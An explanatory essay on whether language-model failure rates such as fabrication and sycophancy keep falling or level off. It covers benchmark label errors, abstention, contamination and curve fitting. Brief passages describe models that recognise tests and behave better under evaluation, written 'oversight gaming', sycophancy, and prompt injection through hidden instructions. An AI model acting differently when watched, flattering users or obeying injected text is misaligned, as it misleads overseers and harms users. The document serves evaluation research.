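# Whether language model failure rates fall towards zero or level off above it

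## What a failure rate is and how it can change from model to model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes invent facts or flatter their users. Developers measure how often these failures happen, and many of the rates fall from one model to the next. Suppose a rate falls from 10% to 1% over several models. Those two numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the rate will keep falling towards zero or level off above it.

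A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. It means little without its unit, which is whatever counts as one opportunity, such as a claim, a response, a conversation, a task, or a single step of a task.

A generation is one released model version in a developer's sequence. A developer can run several sequences at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model family, lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Comparing o3 with gpt-5-main would therefore mix two sequences. Dated updates count as generations too, because behaviour can change while the name stays the same. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, and left an earlier version in service. Some generations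 involve a new training run and others only a few months of adjustment, so a given number of generations does not correspond to a fixed length of time.

A residual floor is a level above zero that a failure rate approaches but does not fall below as models improve. A failure rate falls towards zero if it eventually drops below any given level above zero, even if it never reaches zero.

### Fabrication and sycophancy

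Fabrication means stating something false or unsupported as fact. Most sources call it hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind that post, give a formal version. Take the set of all plausible outputs and divide it into valid outputs V and errors E. The error rate is the probability that an output x, drawn from the model, lands in E:

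err = Pr[x ∈ E]

For fabrication, E contains every output with one or more plausible falsehoods, so a biography counts as one failure whether it has one wrong date or ten. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which count as three failures in three opportunities.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user against the evidence or against the user's own interest. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a definition popular among researchers, which is the tendency to give responses that match a user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts with the user's opinion, from social sycophancy, which is excessive praise,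 validation and acceptance of a mistaken framing.

Substantive sycophancy is fairly easy to count. An experimenter poses the same task twice, changes only the user's stated opinion, and checks whether the answer changes. Social sycophancy is harder to count, since the model's underlying judgment may not change and some warmth is appropriate in some conversations. Evaluators have to decide how much is too much, perhaps by comparing the model with what people write in the same situation. This is one reason many sycophancy results are scores rather than rates. For example, OpenAI's system card gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and gpt-5-main 0.052, where higher means more sycophantic. An average score can fall because failures became rarer or because they became milder, and the average alone does not show which.

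### Claims and responses

Suppose a model gets 1% of its factual claims wrong and a typical response contains eight claims. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes the next no more or less likely to be wrong, the chance that all eight are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself eight times, or 92.3%. The remaining 7.7% of responses contain at least one error. For an error rate p per claim and n claims per response, the general formula is:

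share of responses with an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of its 20-claim responses will contain at least one error. For only 1% of its eight-claim responses to contain an error, the model would have to get no more than about one claim in 800 wrong.

The unit can also change the apparent trend. Suppose the next model halves its error rate to 0.5% per claim but writes responses twice as long, with sixteen claims each. The share of responses with an error is again 7.7%, so an accurate count of responses shows no progress even though the error rate per claim has halved.

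Real errors do not follow the formula closely. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, reports error rates per claim and per response for the same models. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong and gpt-5-thinking 4.5%, a fall of 65%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell by 78%, from 22.0% to 4.8%. If errors were independent, a 4.5% error rate per claim and roughly seven and a half claims per response would produce errors in about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, six times the measured figure. Part of the gap arises because the per-claim rate includes minor errors and the per-response rate does not. Errors may also cluster in a few bad responses. The formula can therefore show how much the two rates might differ, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the one you need.

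A small rise in a success rate can mean a large proportional fall in the failure rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, with web search on, the share of ChatGPT answers without errors rose from 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 93.9% for its successor. The failure rate therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, a drop of about 30%. With search off, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0% between the same two models. A failure rate describes a model in a particular setting, and a trend in one setting may not hold in another.

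### Right, wrong and abstained

A model can also abstain from a factual question, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, so each question has three possible outcomes. SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI published the results for o4-mini and its successor in *Why language models hallucinate*. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them by division.

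| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Accuracy, the share of right answers, doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The newer model's accuracy is two percentage points lower, so a scoreboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, even though the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers. A user who acts on a confident falsehood is much worse off than one who reads "I don't know". Accuracy also favours guessing. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a model that abstains has none.

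The last two rows matter because published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. Between the two models, wrong answers fell by 65% as a share of all questions, mostly because gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted fewer questions. As a share of attempted questions, they fell by only 28%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini is still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempts on this test.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, the denominator in the bottom row. On that measure Grok 4 and GPT-5, each with 39% accuracy, had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. They answered about 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly. On the firm's updated leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini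 4 Argon, while the highest accuracy is 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The 4% leaves out every question that Argon answered correctly, so Argon's share of wrong answers among all questions must be lower still.

A failure rate depends heavily on how the test's questions were chosen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), most questions had to induce a hallucination from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to be included in the test. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, o4-mini's 75% failure rate on them doesn't show how often it misled ordinary users.

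Abstention also complicates the idea of a floor, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a fabrication rate of zero, though nobody would want it. Jackson and colleagues score models by right answers minus wrong ones, and they acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. That is correct, but it leaves open the harder question of whether fabrication can fall to zero in models that still answer most of what people ask. A fabrication rate should therefore be reported with the abstention rate.

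### Four shapes

If the unit, the setting and the treatment of abstentions stay fixed, the failure rates of successive model generations form a series. The series can take four main shapes. The numbers below are invented, and each series starts at 10%.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional decline | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 0.31% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
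| Slowing decline | 10% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Decline to a floor of 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reversal | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | – | – |

In constant proportional decline, or exponential decline, each generation of models removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, half in this example. The absolute gains shrink, from five percentage points to two and a half and so on, so the line seems to flatten on an ordinary chart even though the failure rate is still halving with each generation.

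In a slowing decline, each generation removes a smaller fraction of the remaining failures than the one before. The series in the table is 10% divided by the generation number, which is a simple power law. The second generation removes half of the failures, and the tenth removes only a tenth of them. The rate still falls towards zero, but it takes a hundred generations to reach 0.1%, so the difference between this and levelling off above zero may not matter within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

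The third series has a residual floor that stays at 1%, and the part of the failure rate above it halves with each generation. At generation six, this series is lower than the slowing one. At generation ten, both are at about 1%, which is the case this section began with. By generation twenty, the slowing series has halved, while this one is still at about 1%. Telling them apart sooner requires fitting curves to the data, and a handful of releases usually doesn't provide enough.

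A reversal is a series in which a later generation does worse than an earlier one. One example comes from a test in which OpenAI asks about scientific charts after removing the images, so the model should point out that there is no chart. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, o3 failed 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it gives 54% with lenient instructions about the format of the answer and 89% with strict ones. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts that demanded a specific format, such as a bare integer, which the model followed instead of abstaining. OpenAI had split the test into two versions by then, so the earlier and later figures are only roughly comparable. But the failure rate rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in both versions, while the rate of deceptive responses in ordinary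 traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

An apparent improvement can also be just a return to an earlier level, which is easy to miss if the record starts late. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini models. The last two scores alone would suggest a clear improvement, but the first and third do not differ by a statistically reliable amount.

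These shapes have long been studied in learning curves, which plot a learner's error against its amount of practice or training data. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the evidence for machine learning and found exponentials, power laws and curves that get worse with more data. They advise allowing for error that levels off above zero in many problems, and conclude that no universal model exists. Model generations are a far less regular unit than the training examples on their horizontal axis, so their results suggest which shapes to look for but not which to expect.

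*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also warns that averaging different curves can be enough to produce a plateau. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, with 9 percentage points coming from easy cases and 1 from hard cases. If the easy-case failures halve with each generation and the hard-case failures shrink by only 5%, the total runs 10%, 5.5%, 3.2%, 2.0%, 1.4%, 1.1%. This is an apparent floor, because the total seems to level off above zero while both parts are still falling towards zero. Faults in the test itself can also produce an apparent floor.

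The shape of the series is evidence about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. If a failure rate keeps falling by a similar proportion with every release, ordinary engineering seems to be working, and the main question is whether the rate will fall fast enough. If the rate levels off above zero, the cause might be mundane, such as questions that nobody could answer, or it might be something in the way developers train models that more of the same training will not remove. Developers mostly publish comparisons of a new model with its predecessor. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. Even if that is true, a single decrease is compatible with all four shapes.

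## Assembling failure rates that can be compared across models

Telling the four shapes apart requires failure rates from several model generations, all measured the same way. An outsider usually has to assemble these from separate releases. Tests, graders and settings also change between releases, and any of those changes can affect the failure rate more than the new model does.

### Keeping the measurement fixed

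Failure rates can be compared across models only if every model answers the same version of the same questions under the same configuration. Even a developer testing its own models can get this wrong. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and on 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

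The grader and the scoring rule also have to stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores of 63.1 for GPT-5 and 64.2 for GPT-5.1. But HealthBench can reward long answers, and GPT-5.1's were much longer, so OpenAI also publishes scores adjusted for length. With that adjustment, GPT-5 scores 57.7 and GPT-5.1 scores only 50.9. A series can use either version, as long as every point uses the same one.

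The unit also has to stay the same throughout a series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual errors both per claim and per response, so a reader can use it to extend a series in either unit, but can't combine per-claim and per-response rates in one series.

Tool access can change what a test measures. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The test is easier for models that can open those records.

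Reasoning effort is the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, and users or developers can often set it. For the August release, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting in deployment because the vast majority of use is at that setting. Many of the alignment results in the Astra card come from the maximum setting. A series should compare models at one setting, or compare whole curves across settings, as OpenAI does in the July card for GPT-5.6.

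Each data point should include the number of failures and opportunities as well as the percentage, with abstentions in a separate column. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI reports that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. The counts were 34 and 73, so the comparison is based on only 107 flags despite the large sample.

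The most reliable way to meet all these conditions is to rerun the old models alongside the new one. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did this for SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts models since GPT-4o. The center checked its setup by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

Earlier models can't always be rerun as they were first tested, because developers withdraw old models and keep updating the ones in service. OpenAI says its comparison values for earlier models come from recent snapshots, which may differ slightly from the versions it tested at launch. "GPT-5.5" may therefore refer to different versions in two system cards, so each point in a series should include the date of the version tested.

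OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest, because policies, graders and datasets change. This makes it unreliable to copy scores from successive cards into one table. If nobody can rerun the old models, a weaker substitute is to combine only the comparisons within each card. For example, if one card shows a 30% fall in the failure rate from model A to model B, and the next shows a 40% fall from B to C, then C's failure rate is estimated at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of A's, a fall of 58%. This assumes that both tests would show the same proportional change, which fails badly when a test contains many errors of its own.

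### How label errors create an apparent floor

A label error is a mistake in the answer key or by the grader, so that a correct response counts as a failure or the reverse. Let p be the model's true failure rate, a the share of correct responses that the test marks wrong, and b the share of real failures that it misses. A fraction p of all responses are failures, and the test catches 1 − b of them. The remaining 1 − p are correct, and the test wrongly counts a of those as failures too. Adding the two groups gives:

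measured rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the test marks 3% of correct responses wrong and misses no failures.

| True failure rate | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 12.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

From left to right, the true rate falls twentyfold, but the measured rate falls less than fourfold. In the last step, the true rate halves, while the measured rate drops by only about an eighth. Anyone who plotted the bottom row would think the rate was levelling off.

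Rearranging the formula shows where the apparent floor comes from:

measured rate = a + p(1 − a − b)

As the true failure rate p approaches zero, the measured rate approaches a, the share of successes that the test wrongly counts as failures. Missed failures distort the trend less. If a is zero and the test misses a fifth of all failures, true rates of 10%, 5% and 2.5% appear as 8%, 4% and 2%. These measured rates are too low, but they still halve each time.

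When a test makes both kinds of error, the bias can change direction partway through a series of models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a language model grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. This grader understates the failure rate of any model that truly fails more than 25% of the time and overstates it for any model that fails less often. At those error rates, a real fall from 40% to 2% would appear as a fall from 34% to about 11%.

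If you know a and b, you can solve for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language model graders. Evaluators estimate a and b by having people label a sample of responses that the grader has also judged.

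The correction works well only when failure rates are high. If the measured rate is 3.5% and b is zero, the true rate is about 0.5% when a is 3%, 1% when a is 2.5%, and zero when a is 3.5%. Estimating a to within half a percentage point takes roughly 4,500 correct responses that people have checked by hand. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human-labelled responses to narrow the corrected accuracy to a range of ten percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 1% from 0.5%.

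For a rate this low, it takes less work to check only the responses that the grader counted as failures. A rate of 3.5% on 2,000 responses means 70 counted failures, and a person can read them all. If 60 turn out to be correct, the model actually failed ten times, or 0.5%. Checking a smaller sample of the responses that passed then gives some idea of how many failures the grader missed.

Evaluators should do this for every model in the series. Lee and colleagues show that estimates of a and b can carry over from one set of responses to another if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where that condition failed. He had Mistral Large grade biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and for each model he estimated 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts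 carry no information. The estimate was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In biology, using one correction for both models could produce a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

### Audits of well-known tests

Label error rates of 3% or more are common. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen popular tests, many of which researchers had stopped using because models scored so well. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one got wrong. They removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, corrected errors in the answer keys, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

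Faulty questions inflated the failure rate on SVAMP, a test of simple arithmetic word problems. The researchers sampled 300 questions, removed 27 and corrected the answers to three. Before this cleaning, the models made 18.8 errors on average, a failure rate of 6.3%. On the remaining 273 questions, they averaged 4.3 errors, or 1.6%. In eight of the fourteen tests where the researchers could make this comparison, faulty questions caused more than half of the apparent failures. The true number of faulty questions may be higher, because the method can't find one if every model agrees with the answer key.

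The remaining errors on an old test can be real failures rather than noise. Faulty questions explained only 5% of the errors on high-school mathematics, and almost every model still got at least one question wrong on almost every cleaned test. Label noise had obscured these real failures as well as causing some correct answers to be marked wrong. Some of the failures were systematic. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

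OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark whose scores seemed to be levelling off. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether a model's fixes work. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the instructions, so many valid solutions fail.

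That share comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. The best model failed 19%, so faulty problems could account for most of its failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that test too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate team of software engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so their failure rate of 19.7% was lower than the estimated share of broken tasks.

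This is possible because a model can still pass some broken tasks. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was automatic tests that check too little, so incomplete work can pass. Such tests raise b, and overly strict tests raise a. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The share of broken tasks in a benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of its apparent floor, and an audit has to report whether each fault raises or lowers the score.

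HealthBench is a less certain case. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it believes the test "is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", meaning that errors and disagreements in the grading now limit the score. GPT-5 scored 57.7 after adjustment for length, and Astra, which is more than a year newer, scores 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' work, the same two models score 46.2 and 64.7. OpenAI adds that gains on the newer test have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better. This is good evidence that the models kept improving at something while the HealthBench score barely changed, but weaker evidence that noise explains the plateau, because OpenAI bases its claim on this pattern and not on a count of faulty items.

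### Tests built from failures

Developers often build tests out of conversations in which their models did badly. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which measure how models handle potentially harmful requests, use difficult conversations from real ChatGPT use in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". To measure factual errors in the August update, OpenAI uses three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the responses for errors.

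Hard test sets are useful because they reveal differences between models quickly. If a model fails once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a random sample of a few thousand may contain no failures. But as with SimpleQA, the percentages from a hard set don't describe everyday use. OpenAI warns that the Production Benchmarks' "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

Such tests can also distort the trend. Suppose each generation halves the failure rate in ordinary use, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and each new model fails only on cases that its predecessor also failed. If the developer rebuilds the test every time from the predecessor's failures, each new model will fail 50% of it. The published failure rate will seem to have levelled off at 50%, although the rate in ordinary use is still halving.

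A hard set that never changes can also mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one about 10% of the time. The failure rate appears to have dropped by 90%, even though both models fail equally often overall. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It says that older models do worse on that set, as expected, because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. The same selection affects the user-flagged conversations, especially when OpenAI counts how often a new model repeats the exact error that a user had flagged.

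Once a set of hard questions is final, later models can be compared on it fairly safely, as long as none of their failures were used to build it. The set may still overrepresent cases where failure rates fall slowly. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the failure rate on hard cases alone would fall by only 5% in a generation when the overall rate nearly halved.

A sample of ordinary use is much better for estimating the level of a failure rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes a method called deployment simulation, which samples past conversations from users who allow this, removes the model's final reply, has the new model write another, and labels the result with an automatic grader. OpenAI used it to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew,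 the estimates for disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. It compared the two models using simulated rates for both, so that flaws in the method would largely cancel out.

### Retired tests

Developers tend to drop a test once models do well on it. Vendrow and colleagues describe accuracy climbing to around 90% or 95%, after which researchers attribute the remaining errors to noise and move on to something harder. The record therefore stops at failure rates of 5% to 10%, just above the rates at which a slow decline towards zero begins to look different from levelling off.

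One of OpenAI's retired tests covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the failure rate fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 2.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and 0.0% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra card instead reports results against a stronger automated attacker, where the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Joining the two records would show a jump from 0% to almost 4% only because the attack changed.

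### Contamination and evaluation awareness

Contamination, where a model saw a test's questions or answers during training, can lower the failure rate on that test without lowering it on new questions. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem, looking for signs that they remembered it. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Newer models have had more chances to train on an old public test, so contamination can look like steady progress and hide a failure rate that has levelled off above zero.

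Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose a model fails 4% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, its measured failure rate is 3.6%. If its successor behaves identically but recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.6%, even though the successor fails just as often for users.

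OpenAI points out that the opposite can also happen, with a model acting carelessly because it wrongly believes that it is in a toy environment. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model often considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the model's actions.

Evaluators check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is aware of being tested. OpenAI has another model read this text and distinguish metagaming from oversight gaming. Metagaming is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the tested model. Oversight gaming is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI suggests treating tests with written metagaming much like contaminated ones.

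One useful check is to remove every case in which either model's reasoning mentions a test, then compare the models again. When OpenAI did this for the 54,218 coding tasks, the result changed little: Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol before the removal and about 57% fewer after it. The check can miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing so, and OpenAI warns that such reasoning may become harder to read as training continues.

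### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a series

1. Check that every point uses the same questions, grader, scoring rule, unit and denominator. If any of these changed, split the series there. Reject a trend that depends on joining the pieces, unless someone ran at least one model under both versions.
2. Look for the model's version date, tool access and reasoning effort at each point. Leave out points that lack them.
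3. Ask for the number of failures and the number of opportunities. A change that rests on a handful of failures shouldn't decide the shape.
4. Read the abstention rate beside the failure rate. If abstentions rose, recalculate the failures as a share of the questions attempted.
5. Find out how the developer chose the questions. If they came from one model's failures, leave that model out. If the developer rebuilds the set for each release, reject the series as evidence of a long-term trend.
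6. For each model, have people check the responses that the grader counted as failures, and a sample of those that it passed. If more than half of the newest model's counted failures are label errors, don't use the uncorrected series to judge whether there is a floor.
7. Before accepting a plateau, look for an audit of the items that models still fail. Before accepting a decline, look for similar results on unpublished questions and in cases where the model shows no sign of recognising a test.
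8. Use the percentages as estimates of everyday failure only if the test samples everyday use. A series from a hard set can pass every other check and still support claims only about change on that set.

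## Testing whether a rate is heading to zero or to a floor

Even a series that passes the whole checklist can be hard to read, because a rate heading to zero and a rate heading to a floor may look alike for several generations. The standard approach is to write down a formula for each and see which one fits the data better. For constant proportional decline, the formula is:

r(t) = a·kᵗ

For decline to a residual floor, it is:

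r(t) = c + a·kᵗ

Here r(t) is the failure rate after t new generations, so the first model in the series has t = 0. The fraction that remains after each generation is k, so if k is 0.65, each generation removes 35%. In the first formula, a is the first model's failure rate. In the second, c is the floor and a is how far the first model's rate is above it. Setting c to zero turns the second formula into the first, so the question is whether fitting the data requires a c above zero.

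A model can keep producing new failures forever even if its failure rate falls towards zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper, covers algorithms that make infinitely many errors but whose error rate tends to zero. An example would be an algorithm that erred only on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th outputs, and so on.

### Straight lines and bends

On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the drop from 8% to 4% is as long as the drop from 2% to 1%. The first formula becomes a straight line, because log r(t) = log a + t·log k. The second starts out nearly straight, then flattens as a·kᵗ becomes small compared with c.

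In the example below, the first series has a floor of 1%, and the part above the floor halves with each generation. The second series has no floor and falls by 35% each time.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 1% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 2.75% | 1.88% | 1.44% | 1.22% | 1.11% |
| Fall from the previous generation | – | 44% | 39% | 32% | 23% | 15% | 9% |
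| No floor | 8.0% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.93% | 0.60% |
| Fall from the previous generation | – | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The falls in the second row get smaller, which produces the bend on the plot. Both series go from 8% to about 1.4% in five generations, so comparing only the first and fifth models doesn't distinguish them.

A bend only shows that the decline is slowing. A power law, such as 10% divided by the generation number, also bends on this plot, but it keeps falling towards zero.

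### How much data it takes

A measured failure rate depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the sample. The sampling error, or standard error, is the typical size of this effect. For a failure rate r and n independent prompts, it is:

sampling error = √(r(1 − r)/n)

With 2,000 prompts and a true rate of 8%, the sampling error is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,000) = 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points. The measured rate will be within one sampling error of the true rate about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. The table uses 2,000 prompts per model, and its last row gives the sampling errors for the series with the floor.

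| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, floor of 1% | 160 | 90 | 55 | 38 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Expected failures, no floor | 160 | 104 | 68 | 44 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Gap between the rates, in points | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Sampling error, in points | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The gap between the two curves stays below two sampling errors for the first five generations. The curves cross at generation five, and separating them on that model alone would take more than six million prompts.

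In practice the problem is harder, because nobody knows a and k in advance. An analyst who believes there is no floor can adjust both until the curve fits. For the series with the 1% floor, the best curve without a floor falls by 37% per generation, giving rates of 7.6%, 4.8%, 3.0%, 1.9% and 1.2%. Each is within one sampling error of the true rate. A statistical test with a 5% false positive rate would detect this floor only about a third of the time.

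Testing two more generations would raise the chance of detecting the floor to about 90%. The seventh generation should produce about 22 failures if the floor exists and 12 if the rate is still falling by 35% per generation. Testing only five generations on 10,000 prompts each would give about the same chance, but it would take 50,000 prompts instead of 14,000. Later models are more informative because the two curves differ more once the failure rate is close to the floor.

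The same fits show which floors the data allow. In the table below, a floor is allowed if the best curve with that floor doesn't fit significantly worse, at the 5% level, than the best curve overall. The ranges are approximate and assume that the measured rates match the true ones.

| True series | Floors allowed after five generations | Floors allowed after seven |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 1% | 0 to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
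| No floor | 0 to 1.5% | 0 to 0.6% |

A range of two sampling errors either side of a single model's failure rate works badly near zero, where it can include negative rates. Wilson intervals avoid this problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) uses them in its study of coding models that invent software package names. For 29 failures in 2,000 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1.0% to 2.1%.

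### Releases that jump

All these calculations are optimistic because they assume that each release falls exactly on a smooth curve. In the example, the best curve without a floor is furthest off at generation five, where it gives 1.2% and the true rate is 1.44%. If the fifth model happened to fail a sixth less often than the trend, that would be enough to hide the floor, and testing it on more prompts would not help.

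Real releases can depart from a trend by far more than that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measures how often models give a wrong answer, rather than declining, when they fail to answer a factual question correctly. The rate was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models. No smooth curve describes a change like this. In several other model families, newer models gave fewer correct answers than their predecessors, and some later generations partly recovered.

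A plateau can also end abruptly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems with no valid solution, such as a steel beam under a load that would already have made it collapse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected one, and Opus 5.5 rejected all 20. The failure rate looked stuck near 100% after the first two models and fell to zero with the next release, although 20 beams are too few to rule out a remaining rate of several percent.

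An earlier result suggested that this plateau might not last. When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether the load or speed was feasible in a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible design, including ones it accepted when asked for a full solution. The model could recognise the problem but didn't act on it. A plateau seems less likely to be permanent if the model already succeeds on the same items when asked differently, though a single case can't show how reliable that sign is.

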